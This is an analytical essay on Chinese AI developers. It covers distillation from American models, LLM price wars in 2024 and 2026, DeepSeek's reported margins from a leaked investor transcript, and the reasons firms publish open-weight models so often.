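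How much they gained is less certain. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, but Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion. Even 36 billion tokens of output from American models would be a thousandth of that. Distillation can therefore be the core of a company's strategy only if those tokens are unusually useful, for example for teaching an almost finished model to write code or use other software. The agencies say Moonshot sought these abilities, among others. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes the more modest claim that distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, as quoted by Just Security.

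According to CyberScoop, the American agencies believe that Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they think the government probably knew about it. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies follow American ones, but not that they do so on the state's behalf.

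### If the leader slowed down

Developers that follow a leader save money because the leader has already paid for the failed attempts. Each stronger American model shows Chinese developers what is possible, and some can train on its outputs. If American companies stopped releasing such models, this help would eventually run out.

If American developers stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would still have the existing ones to match and query, so they would probably keep up their pace until they had drawn level. After that, each would have to pay for experiments that nobody had tried. Competition at home might then hold them back, because it would often be cheaper to wait for another company to go first. A company that made an expensive discovery could expect its rivals to hire away the researchers behind it, and rivals could copy the discovery even sooner if the company published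 the model's weights.

A Chinese company might decide that trying to pass Anthropic is worth the risk, because the first to succeed would win customers and investors all over the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 but warned that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing a blunter version of this argument, that America cannot slow down because China won't. If Chinese developers are mostly followers, that argument leaves out how much of their speed comes from America.

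Chinese experts have expressed mixed views on slowing AI development. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount." *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found more scepticism than rejection. State media attacked Amodei's essay mainly for how it portrayed China and said little about the slowdown itself. Some influential Chinese policy experts privately showed interest in a slower pace.

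Some Chinese companies also plan to do more than follow American developers. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A model that improved itself would depend less on learning from an American one. Nobody has been able to test any of this, because American developers have kept releasing stronger models.

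### How the gap changes Chinese policy

Singer and Sheehan give a different account of the American lead's effect, arguing that China's leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong.

From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders thought the country was catching up with the United States, and they invested heavily and regulated little. By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas. Regulators then cracked down, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion and writing rules for recommendation algorithms.

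The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The following April, the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required everything in a model's training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final rules in July were much softer. DeepSeek's R1 restored the leaders' confidence in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan saw some early signs of renewed control, including new rules on labelling AI-generated content and reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

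China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 was the same in 2021 as in 2018, yet the government treated its technology companies very differently in those two years. This is a problem for the argument from national aims, because the goal alone is not enough to predict whether the government will speed companies up or slow them down.

China's government might have gone easier on its technology companies even if ChatGPT had never appeared, because the economy was weak. Growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent the following June. Singer and Sheehan treat the economy as a second cause, and until 2025 it pushed policy in the same direction as technological confidence did. Since R1, China has had both strong models and a weak economy, so the years after 2025 are the first real chance to see which affects policy more.

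### What would tell the explanations apart

If national aims drive the race, companies should invest where Beijing wants them to, even when customers and investors don't support it. For example, they would keep training large models after private funding ended, or switch to Chinese chips while better foreign ones were still available. On the home-market view, they would do neither. Many developers are adapting their models to Chinese chips, but this is weak evidence for national aims because American controls limit which other chips they can buy.

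Luong's argument implies that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models even when it costs them sales, because the country benefits, and that officials will object if they stop. A company that cared only about its own market would stop publishing its best models as soon as customers were willing to pay for them. Moonshot took a small step in that direction by requiring large commercial hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

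If the companies are followers, their progress should depend on what American developers have recently released, and it should slow some months after American progress does. On the home-market view, their pace should depend mainly on one another. These predictions were briefly tested in June 2026, when new export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 in July. But the suspension was temporary, and according to the American agencies, Moonshot had used Fable to train K3.

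Singer and Sheehan's account suggests that Beijing will regulate its developers more strictly as they approach the American level, particularly if the economy recovers. An American slowdown could then also slow Chinese companies by making their government confident enough to restrain them. The home-market view gives no reason to expect this, since price wars and poaching can be just as fierce whether Chinese models are a month or a year behind.

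## What the price cuts since 2024 show

Prices are a good test of the two explanations because companies announce them on known dates and in exact figures. If the home market drives price competition, Chinese developers should cut prices soon after other Chinese developers do, and undercut them slightly. If rivalry with the United States drives it, their cuts should follow American ones or aim at customers who might otherwise buy American models.

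Developers usually charge API customers one price for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher price for output, the text the model writes. Many charge far less for cached input, which the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

### May 2024, day by day

China's first price war over language models lasted just over two weeks. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for its Ernie 4.0 model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu cut the price of one of its models five days later, and ByteDance launched Doubao on 15 May at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two models free. The speech-recognition company iFlytek cut its prices the next day,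 according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024).

| Date (2024) | Company | Model | Earlier price (yuan per million tokens) | New price (yuan per million tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 input, 2 output | KrASIA |
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 | KrASIA |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro | – | 0.8 | KrASIA |
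| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 | KrASIA |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | – | Free | KrASIA |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark | – | 21 input | Lim |

Accounts of Doubao's price differ because of a mistake over units. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) gives it as 0.0008 Chinese cents per thousand tokens, or 0.008 yuan per million. The correct figure is 0.0008 yuan per thousand, or 0.8 yuan per million. Lv's other numbers confirm this, since ByteDance said it was charging 99.3 per cent less than an industry average of 120 yuan per million, which comes to about 0.8 yuan.

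The 99 per cent cut was therefore relative to what ByteDance said other companies charged. ByteDance's figure for the industry average matched the price of Baidu's Ernie 4.0, although DeepSeek and Zhipu were already selling models for 1 yuan. Doubao was only 20 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek-V2 had been for the previous nine days.

Several of the other cuts were narrower than they looked. Baidu made two lighter versions of Ernie free, and Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product while keeping its better models expensive. The research firm Gartner, in *中国大语言模型启动价格战* (2024), expected the cuts to have very little effect on businesses in the short term, because few businesses were ready to use the models. The start-up 01.AI refused to join in, and its head, Lee Kai-Fu, said on 21 May that it would keep charging 20 yuan for its Yi-Large model.

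Liang Wenfeng said in a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, that DeepSeek had started a price war by accident. It had worked out its costs and added a small margin, Liang said, because "our principle is that we don't subsidize nor make exorbitant profits." According to Liang, ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, which pushed the other large companies to follow. Liang had not expected this, because their costs were much higher and they would have to sell at a loss.

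DeepSeek did have lower costs. As a language model generates text, it stores a working record of the text so far, which takes up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek-V2 used a new design, multi-head latent attention, that shrank this record to between 5 and 13 per cent of its usual size, so each chip could serve more customers at once. However, DeepSeek's gross margin may have been larger than Liang implied. KrASIA put it at over 70 per cent when the company's servers were fully busy, but servers seldom are, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

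### Why prices fall towards the running cost

Suppose two developers have similar models that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, and both charge 5 yuan, earning 4 yuan per million tokens. If one cuts its price to 4.5 yuan and takes all the other's customers, it earns 3.5 yuan on twice as many tokens, or 7 yuan for every 4 it earned before. The other then has a strong reason to cut its price to 4 yuan. The cuts stop only when the price gets close to 1 yuan, because below 1 yuan a developer loses money on every extra token. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It happens when customers can switch easily and see little difference between the products, and when a company that cuts its price can serve all the customers it attracts.

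If one developer can run its model for half a yuan and a competitor's model costs 1 yuan to run, the first can charge just under 1 yuan and still make money, while the competitor would lose money at that price. DeepSeek was in roughly the first developer's position in May 2024.

Most of the running cost comes from electricity and chips, which lose their value over a few years whether or not anybody uses them. 王 (2026), in *词元该如何定价？*, an article by an engineer at the state research institute CAICT, compares a server to a shared car, where the fare per person falls as more people get in. A company can process many customers' requests together and reuse work it has already done. 欧阳 and 黄 (2026), in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*, describe a loop in which lower prices attract more use, which lowers the cost of each token and allows another price cut. Tan Dai, who ran ByteDance's cloud business,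 gave a similar reason for Doubao's price, saying that heavy use both improves a model and makes it much cheaper to run.

A cloud company may even sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. If Alibaba spent 1 yuan to produce a million tokens and sold them for 0.5 yuan, it would lose 0.5 yuan. But a business that builds its software on Qwen may also rent storage, databases and computing power from Alibaba. If those rentals brought in 2 yuan of profit for every million tokens, Alibaba would still make 1.5 yuan overall. KrASIA likens the big companies' models to a storefront for their cloud services. Gartner thought that cheaper APIs would gradually persuade businesses to move AI work from their own computers to the cloud, which is what Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would want.

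Published prices are only a rough guide to what customers pay, so halving the price of a token may not halve a customer's bill. One model may split the same sentence into several times as many tokens as another. 王 describes a test in which platforms all ran the same model on the same arithmetic puzzle, and some used ten times as many tokens as others. Customers also cannot check how much of their input the provider had cached. 王 mentions providers that could reuse 90 per cent of a customer's input but gave the discount for cached input on only 10 per cent.

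### The cuts of 2026

DeepSeek also started the next big round of price cuts. When it launched V4-Pro in April 2026, it charged 24 yuan per million output tokens and blamed the price on a shortage of advanced computing power, Digital Pakistan reported. It predicted that the price would drop sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei was shipping large systems built from its new Ascend 950 chips.

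On 22 May, DeepSeek made permanent a 75 per cent discount on V4-Pro that was due to end on 31 May, according to Zhang, in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. Output now cost 6 yuan and cached input 0.025 yuan. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) noted that the company did not say whether it had received more Huawei chips. Customers' bills stayed the same in June because they were already paying the discounted price, but competitors could no longer hope that the price would soon go back up.

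Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 per cent around the same time. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that other developers followed over the next few weeks.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 75%, made permanent | Reuters |
| Late May | Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 | 99% | Jiang |
| Week of 8 June | Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro | Nearly 70% | Jiang |
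| By mid-June | MiniMax | M3 series | 50% | Jiang |
| June | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 50%, during a sale | Jiang |
| 15 June | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 Mini | New model at half the standard version's price | Jiang |

The list is less dramatic than the one from 2024. Alibaba's discount was part of the 618 festival, an annual shopping sale. ByteDance added a smaller version of its video model for 23 yuan per million tokens, without cutting the price of the standard one. Analysts at Bank of America gave much the same explanation for the round as the one in the two-developer example, pointing to the "limited capability gaps" between Chinese models.

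Competition for consumers works differently, because most Chinese chatbots are free. To offer a better deal than a free app, a company has to pay people to use it. Companies did this nationwide over the Lunar New Year in early 2026, giving away "red envelopes" of money through their AI apps. 艾媒咨询's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026) treats the giveaways as one of the events that brought AI to a mass audience that year. They had little to do with American developers, since neither ChatGPT nor Claude is officially available in China.

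DeepSeek has taken a cheaper approach. Its chatbot remains free, but in late November the Android app began showing users what each exchange would have cost at API prices. 高恒说's *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表* (2026) describes a test in which saying hello would have cost 0.000528 yuan, or 1 yuan for about 1,900 greetings.

### What DeepSeek earns on a token

The best evidence on whether these prices cover costs is a leaked transcript of a four-hour online meeting between Liang and investors on 20 May 2026, two days before DeepSeek made the V4-Pro discount permanent. The host had asked the investors not to record the meeting or pass on sensitive figures, but the transcript spread on the Chinese internet. Momentum Works, which writes about Asia's digital economy, published part of it in English and warned that Liang had not confirmed it.

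According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months. Liang mentioned spreading the cost of a server over three or five years in the accounts. If a server costs *C* yuan and lasts five years, or 60 months, then:

- revenue per month = *C* / 10
- equipment cost per month = *C* / 60
- gross margin = 1 − (*C* / 60) ÷ (*C* / 10) = 1 − 10/60 = 83.3 per cent

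Three months later, The Information reported that DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. The two figures are so close that the transcript is probably genuine, at least on this point. Some of the closeness is luck, though, because the calculation ignores electricity and assuming a three-year server life would lower the margin to 1 − 10/36, or 72.2 per cent.

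DeepSeek's own figures suggest a similar margin. In March 2025 it disclosed that running its V3 and R1 models for a day cost $87,072 and could in theory bring in $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. That is a gross margin of 84.5 per cent, which the press mostly reported as a profit of 545 per cent on costs. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services.

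In October 2026 DeepSeek said that each of its chips could bring in $38 an hour even at its lowest rates. Zephyr, an investment researcher, assumed that a chip costs between $1.50 and $6 an hour and calculated a margin of 84 to 96 per cent. 龙 points out in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* that a proper calculation would also include the costs of energy, networking, storage and maintenance. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* explains that the $38 is theoretical, because DeepSeek multiplied the tokens processed by the public price and has not said what share of those tokens customers pay for.

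DeepSeek made a loss despite a gross margin of 83 per cent on its API. Its overall gross margin was 44.6 per cent, on revenue of 475 million yuan. If nearly all of that revenue came from the API, serving API customers cost about 80 million yuan. Another 180 million or so went on services that earned almost nothing, presumably mostly the free chatbot. This left a gross profit of about 210 million yuan. DeepSeek lost 715 million, so it must have had more than 900 million yuan of other expenses, mainly research and salaries.

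Spending on equipment grew even faster. 张 reports that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in those seven months, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Even if it all went to equipment that lasted five years, the cost would average over 180 million yuan a month, almost three times the company's average monthly revenue. Very little of that cost appears in the API's margin, because most of DeepSeek's computing power goes to training.

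Like Zhipu, DeepSeek therefore loses money as a company, but not on the tokens it sells. Raising the price would shrink the loss, but so would selling more tokens at the current price. By contrast, a company that sells below its running cost loses more with every customer it gains, so it needs another source of profit or a plan to raise prices later.

Some of the companies that cut prices after DeepSeek did in 2024 and 2026 may have been selling below cost, even though DeepSeek was not. Liang told investors that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to produce tokens that it sells for 6, a competitor that spends 4 still makes money at that price, but one that spends 7 loses money. Liang had an obvious interest in telling investors that competitors were inefficient, and no comparable figures for Alibaba or Tencent are public.

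Liang also explained why DeepSeek did not charge more. Anyone can run its open-weight models, so a very high price would encourage other companies to offer them for less. Liang thought no outside host could make a profit at the ten-month price. Liang called this restraint a strategy, arguing that a company that wants a large share of the gains from AI will lose to one content with a smaller share.

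Liang disagreed that cheaper tokens would lead to much more use. According to the transcript, demand at these prices hardly responded to price, so doubling the price would almost double revenue and halving it would bring in few extra customers. This contradicts the loop that 欧阳 and 黄 describe, at least at 2026 prices. The drop from 120 yuan to 1 may well have brought in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. But if further cuts mainly move existing customers between developers, developers as a group lose revenue without gaining much use, which is what involution usually means.

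### Prices go back up

DeepSeek tested Liang's view of demand in August. On the 17th it began charging for both of its main models by time of day, with off-peak prices at half the peak prices. V4-Pro's output price rose from 6 yuan to about 13 off-peak and 27 at peak. The increase ended the "permanent" discount after less than three months and put the peak price above the 24 yuan DeepSeek had charged in April.

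DeepSeek raised the peak-time price of uncached input for its smaller V4-Flash model by 200 per cent to 3 yuan, and of output by 350 per cent to 9 yuan, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The earlier prices must have been 1 yuan and 2 yuan, the same prices that began the price war when DeepSeek charged them for V2 in May 2024. Until the increase, DeepSeek was therefore charging no more for V4-Flash than it had for V2, a far weaker model.

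These figures are still higher than what a typical customer pays. When a program reads the same documents or code repeatedly, nearly all of its tokens are cached input. 龙 reports that Zephyr assumed 97 per cent cached input, 2 per cent uncached input and 1 per cent output. With that mix, V4-Flash costs about 0.12 yuan per million tokens on average off-peak and 0.25 at peak, compared with 0.06 before the increase.

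Charging more at busy times makes much more sense for a company that is short of computing power than for one trying to take customers from competitors, because it drives customers away when they most need the service. Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) reported in July that demand for tokens was growing far faster than many executives had expected, largely because of coding tools and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The two-developer example no longer works under those conditions, because a developer without spare chips cannot serve the customers that a lower price would attract.

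Alibaba has responded to the shortage by rationing its discounted subscriptions. They give programmers up to 90,000 requests a month for about 200 yuan, but Alibaba releases them in small daily batches that sell out within minutes, according to The Wire China. As a result, most people who want this very low price cannot get it.

Other developers also charged more. Zhipu raised its prices in 2026, and by the summer GLM-5.2 cost about 30 yuan per million output tokens. In May 2024 it had been selling GLM-3-Turbo, a much simpler model, for 1 yuan. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July at about 100 yuan per million output tokens. According to prices in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026), this was 50 per cent more than Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 5, though still well below what it charged for its stronger models.

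CAICT, the research institute where 王 works, tracks an average price that converts developers' different ways of charging to a common scale. It rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026). The average doubled despite the big discounts in May and June, which the 2026 figure includes. Use grew even faster. 科学网's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026) reports that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times as many as in December.

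Use grew even as prices rose, which supports Liang's view that something other than price was driving demand. But price may still have mattered to customers, since use might have grown faster if tokens had stayed cheap. Part of the increase in the average price probably came from better models. In August 2026 the models that CAICT monitored generated 78 tokens a second, twice the 2025 average, and almost half could take in a million tokens at once. But customers waited longer for the first word of a reply, 1.26 seconds instead of 0.78, which CAICT attributed partly to larger models and partly to heavier use.

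In May 2024, in the twelve days after Zhipu's first price cut, five companies followed DeepSeek in cutting their own prices. In October 2026, five developers released models within ten days, but only one of them cut its price. Developers were still competing through new models but had largely stopped competing on price.

### Whom the companies were responding to

The companies that cut prices in 2024 were responding to one another. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek-V2, according to ChinaTalk, and OpenAI did not offer its services in China. Alibaba's price of 20 yuan was already far below GPT-4 Turbo's, which was about 70 yuan. Alibaba cut its price to 0.5 yuan, and it had to go below 0.8 to undercut ByteDance, which had gone just below DeepSeek. Baidu's response, four hours after Alibaba's announcement, is even harder to connect with the United States.

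DeepSeek is an exception, because it was not obviously responding to anyone. In 2024 it based its price on its costs. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors that the company had priced one model high because it feared too much demand, that it later cut the price to a quarter of the original, and that employees cheered in the company chat. The transcript doesn't name the model, but the size of the cut fits V4-Pro, which had a high initial price in 2026.

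The 2026 round gives only limited support to the claim in TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) that cheap AI is "a deliberate Chinese strategy" to undermine OpenAI and Anthropic. In the transcript, Liang did predict that OpenAI would face Chinese challengers willing to take a smaller share of the gains, but he immediately said the same about competition inside China. To drive American companies out of business, Chinese developers would have had to keep their prices low for a long time, and DeepSeek raised its own within three months. The other developers did not act as though they had a common plan either. Alibaba ran a seasonal sale, and Moonshot charged more for K3 than Anthropic did for Sonnet.

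The Chinese price cuts hurt American companies, whether or not anyone intended them to. By May 2026 Google had repeatedly lowered its Gemini prices to compete with open-weight models, according to The Next Web. American price cuts spread from July, when OpenAI announced reductions of 80 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a plan to charge more for Sonnet 5, as Liu reported. American developers were losing price-sensitive customers but keeping those who paid most. In August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

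Chinese developers generally did not match these cuts, which suggests that they don't set their prices mainly against American ones. DeepSeek more than doubled its prices in August, and four of the five developers that released models in October left theirs unchanged or raised them. Most could raise prices and still charge much less than foreign developers, because the typical foreign model released in 2026 cost 117.8 yuan on CAICT's scale, almost nine times the Chinese average. Only Moonshot priced a leading model close enough to American ones for a cut by Anthropic to matter much, and its customers include many businesses outside China that can choose between Moonshot and Anthropic.

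American policy affects Chinese prices, probably by pushing them up. DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's high initial price on a shortage of advanced chips, which export controls make worse. A developer that cannot get enough chips has little reason to cut prices to attract more customers.

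## Why the developers publish their models so fast

By October 2026 most Chinese developers had stopped cutting prices, but they were still releasing models within days of one another, and most still let anyone download them. Companies in a crowded market have an obvious reason to release models often. Their reason for giving away models that are expensive to train is less obvious, and people who see a national strategy behind Chinese AI often cite this as evidence.

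The current pace began with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax published strong open-weight models within months, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new models, judges that the best open-weight models came from China by the end of July 2025. They still trailed the best closed ones. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models are about seven months behind leading American releases on average.

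The table lists the main releases since R1. Several of the 2026 dates come from Euronews (2026), Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026), People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) and ifeng's summary of a Bloomberg report.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights | Source for date |
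|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Open | Hugging Face |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Open | Willison |
| July 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | Open | Willison |
| Sept 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Chang |
| Nov 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | Willison |
| Dec 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | Open | IEEE ComSoc |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Open | Willison |
| 11 Feb 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Open | Hugging Face |
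| Mid-Feb 2026 | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 | Closed | Euronews |
| Mid-Feb 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | Open | Euronews |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 | Open | Chang |
| June–July 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | Open | ifeng |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | Willison |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek | V4-Flash, official version | Open | Liu |
| 31 July 2026 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 (video) | Closed | Liu |
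| Early Aug 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Open | ifeng |
| Nov 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | People's Daily |

Fourteen of these seventeen models were open-weight. The list leaves out many smaller models, since Chinese developers released 16 models in September 2026 alone (Ishtiaque, 2026, *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*). Moonshot, which also released Kimi K2.6 in April, released six major versions in sixteen months.

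### The rush before Lunar New Year

In the weeks before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February in 2026, nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek released a new flagship model, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. They hurried because DeepSeek was rumoured to be releasing V4 before the holiday, and they wanted to get attention first or at least avoid being caught off guard, as they had been by R1 a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*.

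Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. According to The Edge Singapore, Zhipu's GLM-5 replaced it about two weeks later as the top open model on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing site. ByteDance and Alibaba released their own models within days. Zhipu and MiniMax had another reason to hurry, because both had listed in Hong Kong in January and had public shareholders to impress. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* reported that both were preparing updates to their main models.

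DeepSeek then released nothing until April. Its competitors had rushed to beat a model that they knew only from rumours.

### Eight weeks in summer

Bloomberg counted five important Chinese releases in the eight weeks to 4 August 2026, ifeng reported: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Seedance 2.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July through its own app and API, and published the weights eleven days later. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported on 29 July that Alibaba had already previewed a competitor, Qwen3.8, and promised to publish the weights of the full model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion. On 31 July DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance announced new models. MiniMax's H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 both generate video and compete directly.

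The eleven-day delay was useful to Moonshot because nobody else could sell K3 while interest in it was greatest. But Moonshot could not meet all the demand itself, and within 48 hours it stopped accepting new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

### Whose releases they follow

Release dates alone are weak evidence of who was responding to whom, because releases were so frequent. If the five summer releases had fallen on random days in those eight weeks, an American model launched on any given day would still have had about a 49 per cent chance of coming within three days of at least one of them (1 − (1 − 7/56)⁵). In September, when a new Chinese model came out every two days, such a coincidence would have been almost certain.

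Reports from the time are better evidence. Several outlets attributed the Lunar New Year cluster of launches to DeepSeek's expected release, and none named an American one. American models mattered as targets. Recode China AI describes GLM-5 as aimed at Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5 as aimed at Google's Gemini 3.0. It puts Chinese developers within three months of the best American models, a smaller gap than Epoch AI estimates. A developer cannot train a large model in a few days, so an American launch affects Chinese releases months later, but a Chinese competitor's plans can lead a developer to release a nearly finished model sooner.

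Chinese releases may sometimes influence when American developers publish their models. OpenAI published its own open-weight models on 5 August 2025, after several delays. A few days earlier, Willison wondered whether OpenAI was waiting until it could beat the Chinese models released in July.

Official events explain little about when developers release their models. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which the Chinese government backs, was under way on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched K3, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Moonshot may well have wanted the attention. But the other summer releases came weeks before or after the conference, and the year's busiest period for releases came before a family holiday.

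A good release brings in money quickly, but its effect soon wears off. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it launched K2.5 (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026) and $200 million in April, according to CCStartup. In June, Moonshot's K2.6 was the second most used model on OpenRouter. By mid-July it had dropped out of the top five, which were all Chinese models (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). Moonshot launched K3 that week.

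Developers that cannot match DeepSeek's costs are under particular pressure. ifeng describes a "DeepSeek death zone" on a chart of price against performance, where a model is either worse than DeepSeek's at the same price or more expensive at the same quality. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba chose to escape it by training better models rather than cutting prices, but every improvement by DeepSeek enlarges the zone.

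### Reasons to give a model away

Alibaba's reason is the easiest to see, because it rents out computers. A business that builds a service on a free Qwen model still needs somewhere to run it, and Alibaba's cloud is an obvious choice. Alibaba therefore publishes Qwen in many sizes and for many tasks, and designs its models, chips and cloud to work together, according to Hugging Face. Its quarterly revenue from AI products was 9.0 billion yuan when Xinhua reported on its first-quarter results, and had reached 17.9 billion by July to September. Open weights can't account for all of this growth, since Alibaba also sells closed models and other companies' models, and Qwen users don't have to rent from Alibaba.

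Moonshot has no cloud business, but it needs customers abroad. Many foreign companies will not send their data to a server that a Chinese company controls, but they can run an open model on their own computers or rent it from an American cloud company. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, used Moonshot's model Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work. At an earlier event covered by Fortune (2025), an executive at Dyna.AI argued that banks and other regulated firms need a model they can audit. Another executive objected that open models come without the customer support businesses need when something breaks.

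Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Publishing the weights also helped Moonshot cope with its shortage of chips, because other companies could run the models for customers it had no capacity to serve.

Publishing may also help a company recruit and keep researchers, because it lets them show their work to the world. Hugging Face found that the most popular research papers on its site came largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek relies on this appeal more than most, but Guo Daya still left the company for ByteDance, which keeps most of its models closed and offered far more money. Secrecy is also worth less in China than it might be elsewhere, because competitors can often hire someone who knows an unpublished method.

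A company can also publish a model to stop a rival from charging for one. This makes most sense for firms that earn their money elsewhere. Xiaomi sells phones, so it would lose little if all models became free, while Zhipu could no longer charge for its main product. Xiaomi has not given this as its reason, and it may just want a good model for its phones. Free models take business from companies that sell closed ones, whatever the intention. Lee Kai-Fu of 01.AI told Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic would be making a great deal of money by now if Chinese open models did not exist.

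### What Liang told investors

Liang Wenfeng gave DeepSeek's reasons in the leaked investor meeting of May 2026. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was angry enough about the leak to pause a funding round, which suggests that the leak is authentic.

Liang began with the size of the market. An ordinary software company might have a market worth a few billion dollars a year, and could lose most of it by giving its product away. Liang thought AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that any company trying to keep that much to itself would meet so much resistance that it would fail. According to the leaked transcript, Liang also thought openness held DeepSeek's staff together, because they were proud of work that other people could use. One competitor, whose name is blanked out in the transcript, also published its models, but Liang thought it did so unwillingly.

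Liang said that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, and that the published version would be the same as the one DeepSeek runs for its customers. He could see no advantage that ByteDance gained from keeping its models closed. He was even willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's results.

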